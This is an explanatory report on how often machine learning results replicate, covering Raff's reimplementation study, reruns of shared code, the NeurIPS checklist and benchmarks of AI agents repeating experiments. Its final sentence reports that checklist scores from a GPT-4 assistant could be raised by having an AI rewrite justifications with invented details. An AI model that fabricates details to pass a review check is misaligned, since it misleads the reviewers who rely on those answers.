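# How often machine learning results replicate, and the error rates AI-run experiments must beat

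## What it means for a machine learning result to replicate

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most research in the field is experimental. A team proposes a method, runs it on some data and publishes how well it did, usually beside the score of an older method. The result replicates if someone who repeats the experiment gets about the same result. Since 2017 researchers have measured how often published results replicate, and their answers depend a good deal on what they repeat and how they count. AI agents (language models that write and run code over many steps) have begun to run experiments too, so the same question now applies to their results.

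### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose a team wants a program that names the kind of land shown in a satellite photograph. The team has 10,000 photographs that people have labelled, and it puts 8,000 into a training set, 1,000 into a validation set and 1,000 into a test set. It keeps the test set out of training and tuning so that the score on it estimates performance on new cases. If one photograph of a field is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model can score well on the second partly by memorizing the first. This is an example of leakage, which happens when information from the test set, or information that nobody would have in real use, reaches the model during training or tuning.

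The next step is training. The model starts from random numbers, and a training program repeatedly adjusts them until the model's answers agree with the labels on the 8,000 photographs. Because the start is random, two runs of the same code can produce different results. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) describes an extreme case in which sixteen training runs of LeNet5, a small image-recognition network, had identical settings but different random starts, and their accuracies ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%.

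Training does not change some settings, such as the size of each update to the model. Researchers call these hyperparameters, and tuning is the search for the values at which a method performs best. A team might train the model 50 times with different settings, score each version on the validation set and keep the best one. It should use the test set only once, after making that choice.

The test set is meant to be used only once because the best of several scores tends to overstate accuracy. At 80% accuracy, a score on 1,000 photographs has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If a team scores 20 equally accurate variants on the test set and reports only the highest score, that score will on average be about 2.4 points above the true accuracy, assuming the variants' errors are independent. In practice, variants misclassify many of the same photographs,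 which shrinks the gap but does not eliminate it. Running many variants and reporting only those that scored well is called selective reporting, and a reader of the paper usually cannot detect it.

The team's model scores 82%. To show that this is an advance, the team also runs the existing method it hopes to beat, usually called a baseline, which scores 79%. The size of the lead depends partly on how hard the team tried to make the baseline do well. Jessica Hullman, in *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*, points out that researchers have a reason to tune their own model at length and neglect the one they want to look bad. Trying fifty settings for the new method and only one for the old can by itself produce a three-point lead.

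Papers often leave out information that readers need to check a result. At the 2018 meeting of NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, Joelle Pineau, then at McGill University and Facebook, reported on a survey of 50 papers on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ninety per cent of the papers gave all the settings of the proposed method, and 60% gave those of the comparison methods. Only 20% explained how the researchers had chosen the settings. Only 5% applied a significance test, which helps readers judge whether a difference could be luck. For example, a three-point lead on a test of 1,000 photographs comes from just 30 photographs and could be luck.

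Last, the team writes the paper and may misreport the work. A number in the table may come from a different run, or the text may describe a procedure that the code does not follow. The team may also release only part of the code, or none. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, used a language model to inspect 100 papers. Authors had released code for 87% of the papers, but the model found the code behind every result it traced in only 8% of the papers.

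The finished table supports at least two claims, where a claim is one checkable statement in a paper. The first is that the new method reaches 82%, and the second is that it beats the old method by three points. One claim can replicate when the other doesn't. If someone repeats the work and gets 79% for the new method and 76% for the old one, they have reproduced the three-point advantage but neither of the original scores.

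### Rerun, reimplementation and replication

There are two main ways to repeat a machine learning experiment. In a rerun, someone runs the original team's code again on the same data. In a reimplementation, someone writes new code from the description in the paper. This report uses "replication" for both.

A rerun checks whether the released materials produce the reported numbers. A reimplementation checks whether the written description is complete enough to work from, and whether the result holds when another programmer writes the code. Reimplementing takes much more work and gives the person repeating the experiment more chances to make mistakes.

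Repeating a machine learning experiment usually doesn't produce exactly the same score. Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, gathered 513 pairs of original and repeated scores from studies that had tried to keep conditions the same. Only 77 pairs, or 15%, matched exactly. Among the rest, 59% of the repeated scores were worse than the originals. Researchers therefore have to decide how close a repeated score must be to count as a replication, and they don't always agree. For example, four teams repeated one paper on automatic essay scoring and found similarly large deviations, and one of the four concluded that the replication had failed.

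One way around this is to set the margin in advance. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI agents repeat published experiments, sets one target result per paper before any agent starts. For one paper, the target is 79.42% accuracy on a public collection of satellite photographs. A run succeeds only if the agent reaches that figure, within a stated tolerance, through an experiment it actually carried out.

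Researchers use the terms for repeating an experiment inconsistently. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020), the report on the 2019 NeurIPS reproducibility programme, classifies repeats by whether they use the same data and whether they use the same code and analysis.

| | Same data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| **Same code and analysis** | Reproducible | Replicable |
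| **Different code and analysis** | Robust | Generalisable |

A rerun belongs in the top left cell. A reimplementation on the original data belongs in the bottom left, and a result that survives it is called "robust". Few other authors follow this scheme. Desai and colleagues call the same reimplementation "independent reproducibility". *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) puts it under "replicability", a word that the NeurIPS report uses only for new data.

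*Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) records that the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, once used "replicability" to mean that a different team worked with the same experimental set-up. The association later swapped the meanings of "replicability" and "reproducibility" to match other sciences. Desai and colleagues cite a review that collected 34 definitions of these and related terms, and a survey at a computing conference in which only 32% of respondents said they could tell the terms apart. A reader told only that some share of papers "could not be reproduced" therefore can't know whether anyone ran the original code.

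### Counting claims, papers or attempts

A replication rate also needs a unit. Take three invented papers.

| Paper | Claims | Attempts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | The team confirmed 7 of the 8 claims |
| B | 1 | 4 | One team confirmed the claim, three did not |
| C | 1 | 1 | The team confirmed the claim |

Suppose a claim replicates if at least one team confirms it, a paper replicates if all its claims do, and an attempt succeeds if it confirms every claim in its paper. Then 9 of 10 claims (90%) and 2 of 3 papers (67%) replicate, and 2 of 6 attempts (33%) succeed. The rates differ because the definitions differ, even though nobody has made an error or hidden anything.

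The replication rate depends as much on the rule for when a paper passes as on the unit being counted. Hullman notes that in a well-known study of 255 papers, a paper passed if at least 75% of its claims held up. Under that rule, paper A in the invented example also passes, and the replication rate for papers rises to 100%.

Measured replication rates also depend on how many of a paper's claims must be confirmed for it to count as replicated. In July 2026 SAI, a venture co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, published the results of rerunning experiments from the papers chosen for talks at ICML, another leading conference. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that of the 105 papers with completed repeats, 34 (about 32%) had more than 40% of their claims confirmed, and 8 (about 8%) had more than 80% confirmed.

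All three units appear in a public challenge that the AI company Hugging Face held that summer. Participants used coding agents to check papers from the same conference claim by claim. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that they made 6,816 attempts on 2,226 papers containing 35,908 claims. Automated judging verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers but confirmed only 266 papers (12%) in full. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

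When several agents try the same papers, the share of attempts that succeed depends partly on which agents are included. Salunkhe and colleagues gave 100 papers to each of four agents. Of the 400 attempts, 73 (18%) succeeded, while the best agent reproduced 27 of the 100 papers. Adding a weak fifth agent would lower the 18% even though the papers would be the same.

### Why an exact match can still be wrong

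In 2018 several teams entered a competition in which programs had to work out the reasoning behind short arguments. According to Belz and colleagues, other researchers recreated six of the systems two years later. One system got exactly its original score, the other five came within 0.036 points of theirs, and the ranking was identical. But the competition data contained accidental clues to the right answers. When the researchers ran the same six systems on a corrected version, the scores were much lower, which showed that the original scores, though accurate, had measured something other than skill at following arguments.

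Rerunning the original code on the original data repeats nearly all of a study's flaws, including bugs in the code, leakage in the data and an untuned comparison method. Reimplementing the method can remove the bugs, and Pineau and colleagues see "significant value" in doing so because released code is not necessarily correct. Removing leakage in the data may require new data, and even then the comparison method may still be badly tuned if whoever repeats the work copies the original settings. Hullman describes four studies predicting civil war in which other researchers reproduced every ranking of the methods but found leakage in all four. After they corrected it, machine learning kept its advantage in only one.

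Desai and colleagues conclude that repeating a result without checking its correctness adds little trust, even when outsiders do it. This seems to slightly understate the value of rerunning code, which does catch mistyped or invented numbers. But the conclusion holds for the kind of error that matters most in the civil war studies, where rerunning the code would have produced the same misleading ranking every time.

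A sound result can also fail to replicate because the person or agent repeating it installed the wrong software, misread a setting or gave up early. This is replicator failure. In the Hugging Face challenge, reviewers disproved some of the supposed falsifications. A replication rate of 60% does not mean that the 60% that replicated are true or that the other 40% are false.

### Why the human rate matters now

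These questions used to concern only people checking other people's work, but that is changing at AI laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its own model, Claude, and that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. The staff still decide which results to trust. Salunkhe and colleagues note that OpenAI describes a similar division of labour.

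Outsiders often cannot inspect how a result was produced, which makes it harder to trust. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with code, but only 38% with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

A laboratory deciding whether to delegate experiments to AI agents needs a reference rate, which is a measured human rate of error or successful replication on comparable work. Knowing that AI makes mistakes is not enough, because people make them too. If agents botch one experiment in ten, the laboratory has a strong reason for caution where careful researchers botch one in fifty, and a reason to delegate more where researchers botch one in three.

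PaperBench tests agents on rebuilding machine learning papers from scratch, and graders award credit for each part of the work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in early 2025 the best agent earned 27% on a matched subset of the papers, against a human baseline of 41%. The agent's score is low, but it is about two thirds of the human score, which may be the more surprising number. These agents are now long out of date.

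RECLAIM tests newer agents but has no human baseline, meaning that no person repeated the same experiments on the same hardware. In 76 of its 400 attempts, the agent followed the paper's procedure faithfully and still got a result outside the tolerance. Without that baseline, Salunkhe and colleagues cannot separate the agents' errors in those runs from ordinary variation between random seeds and machines.

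## Repeating published experiments from the paper or the code

The largest human record of reimplementation in machine learning comes mostly from one person's notes. Edward Raff, a researcher at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, spent eight years writing machine learning methods from scratch, many of them for a free software library called JSAT, and kept records of the papers. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) uses those records to study 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. Raff worked from the papers without looking at the authors' code and replicated 162 of them, or 63.5%. Hullman discusses this study's pass rule.

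### How Raff chose and judged the papers

Every paper had to propose at least one new method, and Raff had to have first tried to reproduce it between 2012 and 2017. Raff otherwise chose papers based on personal interest and the needs of the library. Raff excluded papers by friends, colleagues and advisers, and any paper whose released code Raff had looked at before succeeding. The last exclusion keeps the test independent, but it probably raises the success rate, because people are most tempted to look at the code when they are stuck, and the exclusion removes those attempts.

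A paper passed if Raff's own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. A speed-up only had to be of the same order of magnitude as the paper claimed, so a method that ran 300 times faster could confirm a claim of 700 times. For a comparison between methods, at least 90% of the new method's rankings had to agree with the paper. (In Raff's example, a method that wins on 95% of tasks in the paper must win on 81% in the repeat, but 90% of 95% is 85.5%.) As a last resort, Raff accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones and compared generated images by eye.

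These rules are reasonable but fairly lenient. A paper can pass even if a quarter of its claims fail, including the most important one. Raff also made every judgement alone.

### Which papers replicated

Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten had a statistically significant relationship with success. The counts below come from Raff's appendix, and all the features shown except the last are among those ten.

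| Feature | Papers replicated |
|---|---|
| Readings Raff needed to finish the code | One: 45 of 45. Two or three: 70 of 78. Four or five: 33 of 57. Six or more: 14 of 75 |
| Length of the code | Up to 500 lines: 82 of 103. 500 to 1,500: 50 of 88. More: 30 of 64 |
| Hyperparameters given | Yes: 138 of 192. Partly: 3 of 8. No: 21 of 55 |
| Emphasis of the paper | Experiments: 66 of 80. Mixed: 65 of 91. Theory: 31 of 84 |
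| Hardware needed | Desktop: 135 of 213. Graphics card: 24 of 29. Server: 3 of 3. Cluster of computers: 0 of 10 |
| Authors released code | Yes: 92 of 136. No: 70 of 119 |

The number of readings, which Raff calls readability, has the strongest relationship with success, but the measure is partly circular. Someone whose program isn't working rereads the paper, so failed attempts can involve more readings even when the paper is clearly written. The result for hyperparameters is easier to trust because a reader can check whether a paper lists them without implementing anything. Papers that gave their hyperparameters replicated 72% of the time, against 38% for papers that did not.

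Papers with fewer equations and more tables per page also did better. These two relationships were the weakest of the ten, and 26 tests at the usual 5% threshold can be expected to produce one or two significant results by chance.

Publication year made no difference to whether a paper replicated. Raff says this could mean either that machine learning has no reproducibility crisis or that it has had one for decades. Papers with released code replicated somewhat more often (68% against 59%), but a gap of that size could be chance. Since Raff never read the code, this comparison shows only whether authors who release code also write clearer papers, and apparently they don't, or not by much.

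### When the authors answered

Raff emailed authors with questions about 50 papers. He received replies about 26 and replicated 22 of those (85%). Of the 24 papers for which nobody replied, he replicated one (4%).

The replies may have supplied what the papers had left out, since Raff was often asking about an ambiguous symbol, a missing step or an unstated setting, and a single answer can settle such a question. If so, many of the papers failed to replicate because their methods were incompletely described, and the results themselves may have been fine. If the 24 papers for which Raff got no reply had replicated at the same 85%, Raff would have had about 19 more successes and an overall rate of 71%.

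The other reading is that a reply is a sign of a more reproducible paper. Authors who answer questions may also write more careful papers, and authors who doubt an old result have a reason not to reply. Raff adds that a reply may simply have encouraged more effort. On this reading, persuading the silent authors to write back would have led to fewer additional replications.

The replies weren't randomly assigned, so the data can't separate the two. The gap is so large that both probably contribute to it. The 50 papers were also harder to replicate than the rest. Raff replicated 46% of them, compared with 68% of the other 205, whose authors he did not reach or did not write to.

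### Time to success as the outcome

Raff's longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off. If Raff had stopped after four, the paper would have counted as a failure. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2021) therefore returns to the same papers and analyzes how long success took. Survival analysis comes from medicine, where researchers use it to study how long patients live. Here it is applied to the time until a successful replication, so shorter times are better.

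Raff could recover start and end dates for 90 of the 162 successful reproductions. The median time per paper was 53.5 days, but the mean was 218.8 because a minority of papers took much longer than the rest. These are calendar days, so they include time Raff spent on other things.

The 93 failures had no recorded times. Raff treated each one as an unfinished attempt that had already run for 218.8 days, and found broadly similar results with 53.5 days instead. The model, known as a Cox model, is

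λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) · exp(β · x)

where λ(t | x) is the rate at which unfinished attempts succeed at time t, x lists the paper's features, β holds their weights, and λ₀(t) is the rate for a paper with all features at zero. Each feature multiplies the rate by a fixed factor. Raff estimates a factor of 4.46 for papers in the best readability class and 0.27 for those in the worst. At any given moment, then, an unfinished attempt on a very readable paper was about 16 times as likely to be about to succeed as one on a very unreadable paper, if the two were otherwise alike.

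A more flexible version of the model showed a trend that the 2019 study had missed, with papers published since 2005 taking longer to replicate. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because newer papers could replicate just as often but take more work. The trend is tentative, though, because the simpler model gave publication year a factor of 1.00, meaning no effect.

Raff also replicated papers faster when their authors had released code, even though he had not read it. He suspects that released code made success seem more likely, and so worth more effort. If he is right, a replication rate partly reflects the replicator's confidence in the paper.

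Treating failures as unfinished attempts also has a drawback, because the model provides no way to distinguish a paper that needs another year of work from one that nobody will ever replicate.

### Running the authors' code

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2025), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues compared reruns with reimplementations, using whatever each paper's authors had shared. They chose 30 of the most cited experimental AI papers, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016, years before the main conferences adopted reproducibility checklists. Eight papers needed data or hardware that the team could not get. They spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 and did not contact the authors.

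| What the authors had shared | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data (7 papers) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only (15 papers) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Gundersen and colleagues report success rates of 86% with code and data and 33% with data alone. Both figures include partial successes, which require only one matching experiment. Counting only full successes, the rates are 71% and 7%. Even a full success requires only that every experiment the team completed agreed with the paper. The team completed all the experiments in just three papers, and for one of the six full successes it completed only one experiment out of ten.

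The sample is small. If sharing code made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 86% and 33% would still appear about 6% of the time. Authors who share code may also be more careful, which could explain the gap. Raff's data count somewhat against that explanation, since papers with released code did little better than others when Raff didn't read the code, so the advantage seems to come from using it.

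Poorly described data was the most visible obstacle to replication. In five papers the dataset online did not match the one in the paper, and in four the authors had not said how they divided the data into training, validation and test sets. The team replicated none of these papers, even partly. Gundersen and colleagues also conclude that badly documented code hardly matters as long as authors share it. This conclusion is less certain, because a replicator can notice badly documented code only when there is code to read. Six of the seven papers with this problem replicated at least in part.

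Their paper also wrongly describes Raff's rate as rising from 63.5% to 84% after contact with authors. The 84% covers only the 26 papers whose authors replied, and the 63.5% already includes those papers.

Other reruns have gone much worse. Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022), in *Reproducibility in Computational Linguistics*, drew eight papers at random from the 723 papers that linked to code at a 2021 language-processing conference. They set a fixed budget of time and computing for each paper and asked its authors for help when they got stuck. They reproduced two of the eight, or 25%.

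Most of the six failures had mundane causes, and none is evidence that the papers were wrong. One program crashed after about an hour, another needed a file that was no longer online, and a third relied on scoring software that nobody seemed to maintain. Two came without enough instructions to show which code produced which result. In the last case, the authors eventually sent a fix, but Arvan and colleagues had no time left to test it.

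The two successes are not strong evidence that those papers were right, either. Arvan and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the code produced any results at all. For one of the two papers, they checked five models, and none of the new scores came within 10% of the published score. In the worst case, the score fell from 33.2 to 5.81. They mark the paper as reproduced and suggest that the small dataset and the random order of the data explain the differences. For the other paper, they could run only one pass through the training data instead of the original 200, but still got 87.7% accuracy, compared with the published 90.5%.

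Running existing code succeeded less often than writing new code, partly because Raff could return to a paper for months or years. Old code also depends on other people's software, which changes or disappears, while a replicator writing new code can use whatever works today. The difference could also be chance, since existing code was run for only eight papers. Two successes out of eight are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%, a range that includes Raff's figure.

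### When the system under study has changed

Commercial language models run on their providers' computers, and the providers can update or withdraw them, so rerunning an experiment with its original code may test a different system. Neither Raff nor Arvan and colleagues faced this difficulty.

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) started from 85 papers at two software engineering conferences in 2024. Sixty-nine used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those appeared to come with complete code and data, but 13 of the 18 turned out to be unusable. The team ran the other five up to 30 times each and counted a published number as replicated if it fell inside the range that held 95% of the repeated results. Two of the five papers replicated in part, and the other three did not replicate.

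In one of the failures, GPT-4 had reportedly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs correctly into other programming languages. In fifteen repeats, it translated between 45.6% and 55.3% correctly. The original paper did not say which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick one. The gap could come from the version, the code or a mistake in the original, and nobody can now tell which. In another paper, the new method had beaten the comparison method at summarizing Python and PHP code, but it did worse in both languages when repeated with a possibly newer version of GPT-3.5.

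Passing a replication test could also mean little. In one of the two partial successes, a measure of accuracy called precision ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs with the same settings. The published value of 75.2% fell inside that range, but so would almost any plausible value.

The Association for Computing Machinery awards badges to papers whose code and data reviewers have checked. About half of the papers with the badge for reusable materials no longer met its requirements a year later. Withdrawn models caused some of the problems in the 18 papers, but missing files and unspecified software versions were more common.

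The two partial successes are 40% of the five papers that ran, 11% of the 18 that looked complete, and 3% of the 69 that used OpenAI's models.

### Why a success rate is not a soundness rate

Many of these failures have nothing to do with whether the original experiment was done properly and supports the claims. Some probably happened because the replicator made mistakes or lacked expertise. Raff could not reproduce any of the six papers about Bayesian methods, which express uncertainty as probabilities, or any of the four about fairness. In a 2020 essay for The Gradient, *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Raff blames personal limitations and does not regard either field as irreproducible. Arvan and colleagues say their six failures may reflect their own lack of expertise, and Gundersen and colleagues acknowledge that their code may contain bugs.

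A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *r* be the share of papers that are sound, and *s* the probability that the replicator succeeds on a sound paper. Assume for now that unsound papers never pass. Then the observed success rate *p* is

p = r × s, so r = p / s

Raff replicated 162 papers, or 63.5% of those attempted. If Raff succeeded on 90% of the sound papers, then about 71% of the papers were sound (0.635 / 0.9). If Raff succeeded on only 70% of the sound papers, about 91% were sound. Raff's success rate on sound papers must be at least 63.5%, because the share of papers that are sound cannot exceed 100%. The 162 successes are therefore consistent with a flawless replicator and a literature in which over a third of papers are unsound, or with an entirely sound literature and a replicator who fails on more than a third of it.

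*s* is an average over the sound papers, and it changes with circumstances. Raff reproduced 85% of the 26 papers whose authors replied, so *s* was at least 0.85 for that group if the assumption holds. With the same skill but less help, it would presumably have been lower.

In the Gradient essay, Raff calls the success rate a lower bound because someone else might succeed where Raff failed. This is true for the share of papers that can replicate, but not necessarily for the share that are sound, because some unsound papers also pass. A careful repeat can miss leakage, as happened in the civil war studies, and badly tuned comparison methods, which Raff acknowledges the data cannot reveal. The pass rule also lets some false claims through, since only 75% of a paper's claims have to hold up.

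To allow for this, let *u* be the probability that an unsound paper passes. Then

p = r × s + (1 − r) × u, so r = (p − u) / (s − u)

Neither *s* nor *u* is known for Raff's study, so the table uses invented values to show what share of papers would have to be sound to produce Raff's 63.5%.

| | u = 0 | u = 0.2 | u = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **s = 0.9** | 71% | 62% | 47% |
| **s = 0.7** | 91% | 87% | 78% |

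If the replicator is good and unsound papers pass fairly often, fewer than half the papers may be sound. Estimating *s* would require papers already known to be sound, and estimating *u* would require papers with known faults. None of the four replication teams had either. The same algebra applies when AI agents replicate the papers.

Raff's impressions provide some evidence about why human replication attempts fail. Raff did not record the reasons for individual failures, but recalls mostly unclear notation, missing steps, missing settings and mathematical derivations left to the reader. Raff rarely suspected that a result was false, which suggests that many failures came from incomplete papers or from Raff's own limits. This provides little information about *u*, because a replicator has no reason to suspect an unsound paper that passes.

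### How far Raff's figure can be trusted

One person made all 255 attempts. Another replicator, with different training, would have failed on different papers and perhaps on more of them. The 63.5% has a margin of about six points either way from chance alone, but that margin doesn't include differences between replicators, which can't be estimated from one person's attempts. Raff made the same point and hoped that larger group efforts would follow.

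A second objection, which Gundersen and colleagues raise, is that the choice of papers probably makes 63.5% too high for machine learning papers in general. Raff initially concentrated on widely used methods for the library. Other people had already reproduced many of these, and lecture notes explained them. Gundersen and colleagues also suggest that implementing one statistical method makes the next one easier. That seems plausible, but Raff's success rate had no significant relationship with the year of the attempt, which is hard to reconcile with a large effect of practice.

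Their sample is also biased toward the most cited papers, which many other researchers found useful and which may therefore be more reliable than the rest. Neither study estimates a rate for a typical paper.

The effect of the methods' age is harder to assess. Only 28 of the 255 papers Raff tried to replicate were mainly about deep learning, the family of methods behind today's language models. Raff replicated 27 of them, the best record of any large topic in the study, and credits modern software tools for much of the success with this kind of work, so a newer sample might have had a higher replication rate. But 213 of the 255 papers needed only a desktop computer, and Raff replicated none of the ten that needed a cluster, despite having access to one. Research on large models today is much more like those ten papers, which are too few to give a useful rate.

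## The NeurIPS checklist and the ML Reproducibility Challenge

The group efforts that Raff hoped for had already begun. Conferences were recruiting volunteers to repeat published experiments and pressing authors to make their work easier to repeat. In 2019 NeurIPS did both by introducing a checklist for authors, a policy on releasing code and a public challenge to replicate accepted papers. Pineau and colleagues, who ran the programme, later published data on all three.

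### The 2019 checklist

NeurIPS first tried the checklist on the final versions of its 2018 papers. In 2019 all authors had to complete it when they submitted a paper and again with the final version. For each item they answered yes, no or not applicable.

Of the 17 items, three cover the method (a clear description, an analysis of its complexity and a link to the code), three cover theoretical claims and the other eleven cover experiments. Authors state whether the paper explains how they collected and divided the data, which hyperparameters they considered and how they picked the best ones, how many runs they made, what equipment they used and how much the results varied.

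Almost all authors (97%) said that their paper described its method clearly. This isn't very informative, since an author who thought otherwise would presumably have rewritten the paper. The answers about statistics are more so. The breakdown below comes from *Machine Learning Reproducibility* (Pineau and Sinha, 2019), a talk at that year's conference.

| Does the paper include | Yes | No | Not applicable |
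|---|---|---|---|
| A clear definition of the measure or statistics reported | 87% | 2% | 11% |
| An average and a measure of variation | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Clearly defined error bars | 49% | 15% | 36% |

Error bars show how much a score might change if someone repeated the experiment, so they are relevant to nearly any experiment with a random element. Purely theoretical papers don't need them, but only about 9% of submissions gave theory as their main subject. Since 36% of authors called error bars not applicable and only 13% did not claim to have defined their statistics, at least 23% claimed to have well-defined statistics but called error bars not applicable.

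Some of those authors may have trained a model only once because a second run would have cost too much, in which case the accurate answer was "no". If all 23% had answered "no", the share of authors reporting no error bars would have risen from 15% to 38%.

Papers with more "yes" answers tended to do better in review, though Pineau and colleagues caution that the paper's topic or the reviewers' expectations could explain this. Reviewers answered "yes" 34% of the time when asked whether the checklist had been useful for evaluating the paper. Those who found it useful also gave higher scores, which the organisers take as a sign that it helps both authors and reviewers. That inference seems weak, because a reviewer who likes a paper may be more generous about its checklist too, and a careful author is likely to produce both a good paper and a good checklist.

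### Released code and the reviewers who read it

Under its code policy, NeurIPS expected code only from accepted papers that reported experiments with a new algorithm, and it did not enforce this. Authors could release a new implementation instead of the program that had produced their results, or code that required private data, special hardware or paid software. A paper could therefore comply without giving other researchers a way to rerun its experiments.

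Even so, the share of accepted papers with code rose quickly.

| Conference | Policy on code | Share of submissions with code | Share of accepted papers with code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may submit it | Not given | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Strongly encouraged, and considered in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

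The policy may not have caused the whole increase. ICML reached 67% in the same year by encouraging authors to share code, so authors were probably becoming more willing to share it anyway. The NeurIPS 2019 figures also rely on the authors' own answers. At least one reviewer confirmed the code for 71.5% of the submissions whose authors reported providing it, or about 29% of all submissions. Reviewers can overlook a link, so the true share at submission was probably between 29% and 40%.

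Reviewers noted on 5,298 review forms that code was available. They looked at it in 2,255 of those cases (43%) and found it useful in 1,315 (25%). The form had no question about whether they had run it. On another 3,881 forms, reviewers without code said they wished they had it. This is a fair amount of interest from unpaid reviewers, but they did not look at the available code more than half the time.

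Pineau and colleagues write that they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers. They point to encouraging signs, such as a rise of nearly 40% in submissions, which suggests that the new requirements did not deter authors. Such signs show that researchers tolerated the programme and often took part, but have little bearing on whether published results became more reliable.

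The policy is much the same seven years later. In its current handbook, NeurIPS (2026) encourages authors to upload code and asks them to explain if it won't run on its own. Accepted papers should link to their code. Most now do, but the code was rarely complete in the sample that Iversen and colleagues audited.

### How the checklists spread

Four of the five leading AI conferences now have a reproducibility checklist, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). After NeurIPS, the general AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI adopted one in 2021, and ICML in 2023. AISTATS, a smaller conference on AI and statistics, requires one in its 2026 papers. But *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) lists IJCAI and three computer vision conferences among those that gave authors a checklist without collecting their responses.

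The NeurIPS checklist has also changed. Of the 15 questions in the 2024 version, eight concerned claims, proofs and experiments, and seven concerned matters such as ethics, licences and the treatment of human subjects. Authors must now justify each answer in a sentence or two, and the conference publishes the answers with the paper. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a paper on AI email assistants, reproduces the current instructions. NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection.

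The main computational linguistics conferences adopted their own checklist in 2020 and later replaced it with a broader one that includes ethics. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) checks this newer checklist and the NeurIPS one against a list of 22 known problems in evaluating language systems. The linguistics checklist touches on eight of them and the NeurIPS one on six. Only the linguistics checklist discourages tuning on held-out data.

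The 2019 and 2024 NeurIPS checklists both include a question about how authors chose their hyperparameters, but neither includes one about whether they tuned the comparison method as hard as their own. An author who tried fifty settings for the new method and one for the old could answer every question truthfully without drawing attention to the difference.

### Whether the answers are true

The largest body of evidence comes from Magnusson and colleagues, who analysed the checklist answers for 10,405 submissions to four computational linguistics conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors had to complete the checklist, but their papers did not have to include any of the information it covered. Overall, 63% of the answers were "yes".

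Submissions with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, except for the 664 (6%) whose authors answered "yes" to everything. Their acceptance rate was 3 to 10 percentage points below average, depending on the conference. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors ticked every box to get through the form. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) describes identical answers as bad faith. Some of the 664 may have been excellent papers with nothing missing, but if most had been, the group should have done better than average. The low acceptance rate is also mildly reassuring, because it suggests that reviewers judged the papers rather than the checklist answers.

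Authors seem to have overstated code sharing too. About 46% said they had linked to their code, but if they overstated this as much as NeurIPS authors apparently had, the true share was about 33%. Comments on the forms show that some authors answered "yes" because they planned to release the code later, so not all of the difference is dishonesty.

It is hard to tell from these data whether the checklist changed what authors report. Magnusson and colleagues could compare ten items with 50 papers from 2018, and they found higher reporting rates for eight. But other researchers had checked the 2018 papers by hand, while the later figures come from authors' answers about their own papers. Authors overstate what they report, so some or perhaps all of the gain could come from the change in method. The answers barely changed over the four conferences, so any improvement did not continue.

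Submissions that honestly answered "no" on the checklist had only a modestly lower acceptance rate. Nearly one in eleven submissions with new data neither shared the data nor described how the authors had collected them. The conferences accepted 29% of these, compared with 39% overall.

In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) looked more directly at whether feedback changes what authors do. Before the 2024 NeurIPS deadline, authors could send a draft to a GPT-4-based assistant that compared each checklist answer with the text of the paper. The team received 234 submissions, and in each one the assistant found room for improvement in 8 to 13 of the 15 answers.

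That can't be used as a rate of false answers, because the assistant was often wrong. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 called it inaccurate and 14 called it too strict. In one case it mistook a thought experiment for a real one and responded that the set-up needed more detail.

Authors responded to the feedback mainly by rewriting their checklist justifications. They submitted 40 papers twice, and changed at least one justification in 39 of them. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Of the 35 survey responses that described planned changes to the submission, 14 involved fuller justifications and six involved adding details about experiments, data or computing. The participants were volunteers and the study had no comparison group, so authors might have made even these changes without the assistant. Goldberg and colleagues also found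 that an author could get better marks by having an AI rewrite the justifications with invented details, without changing the paper.

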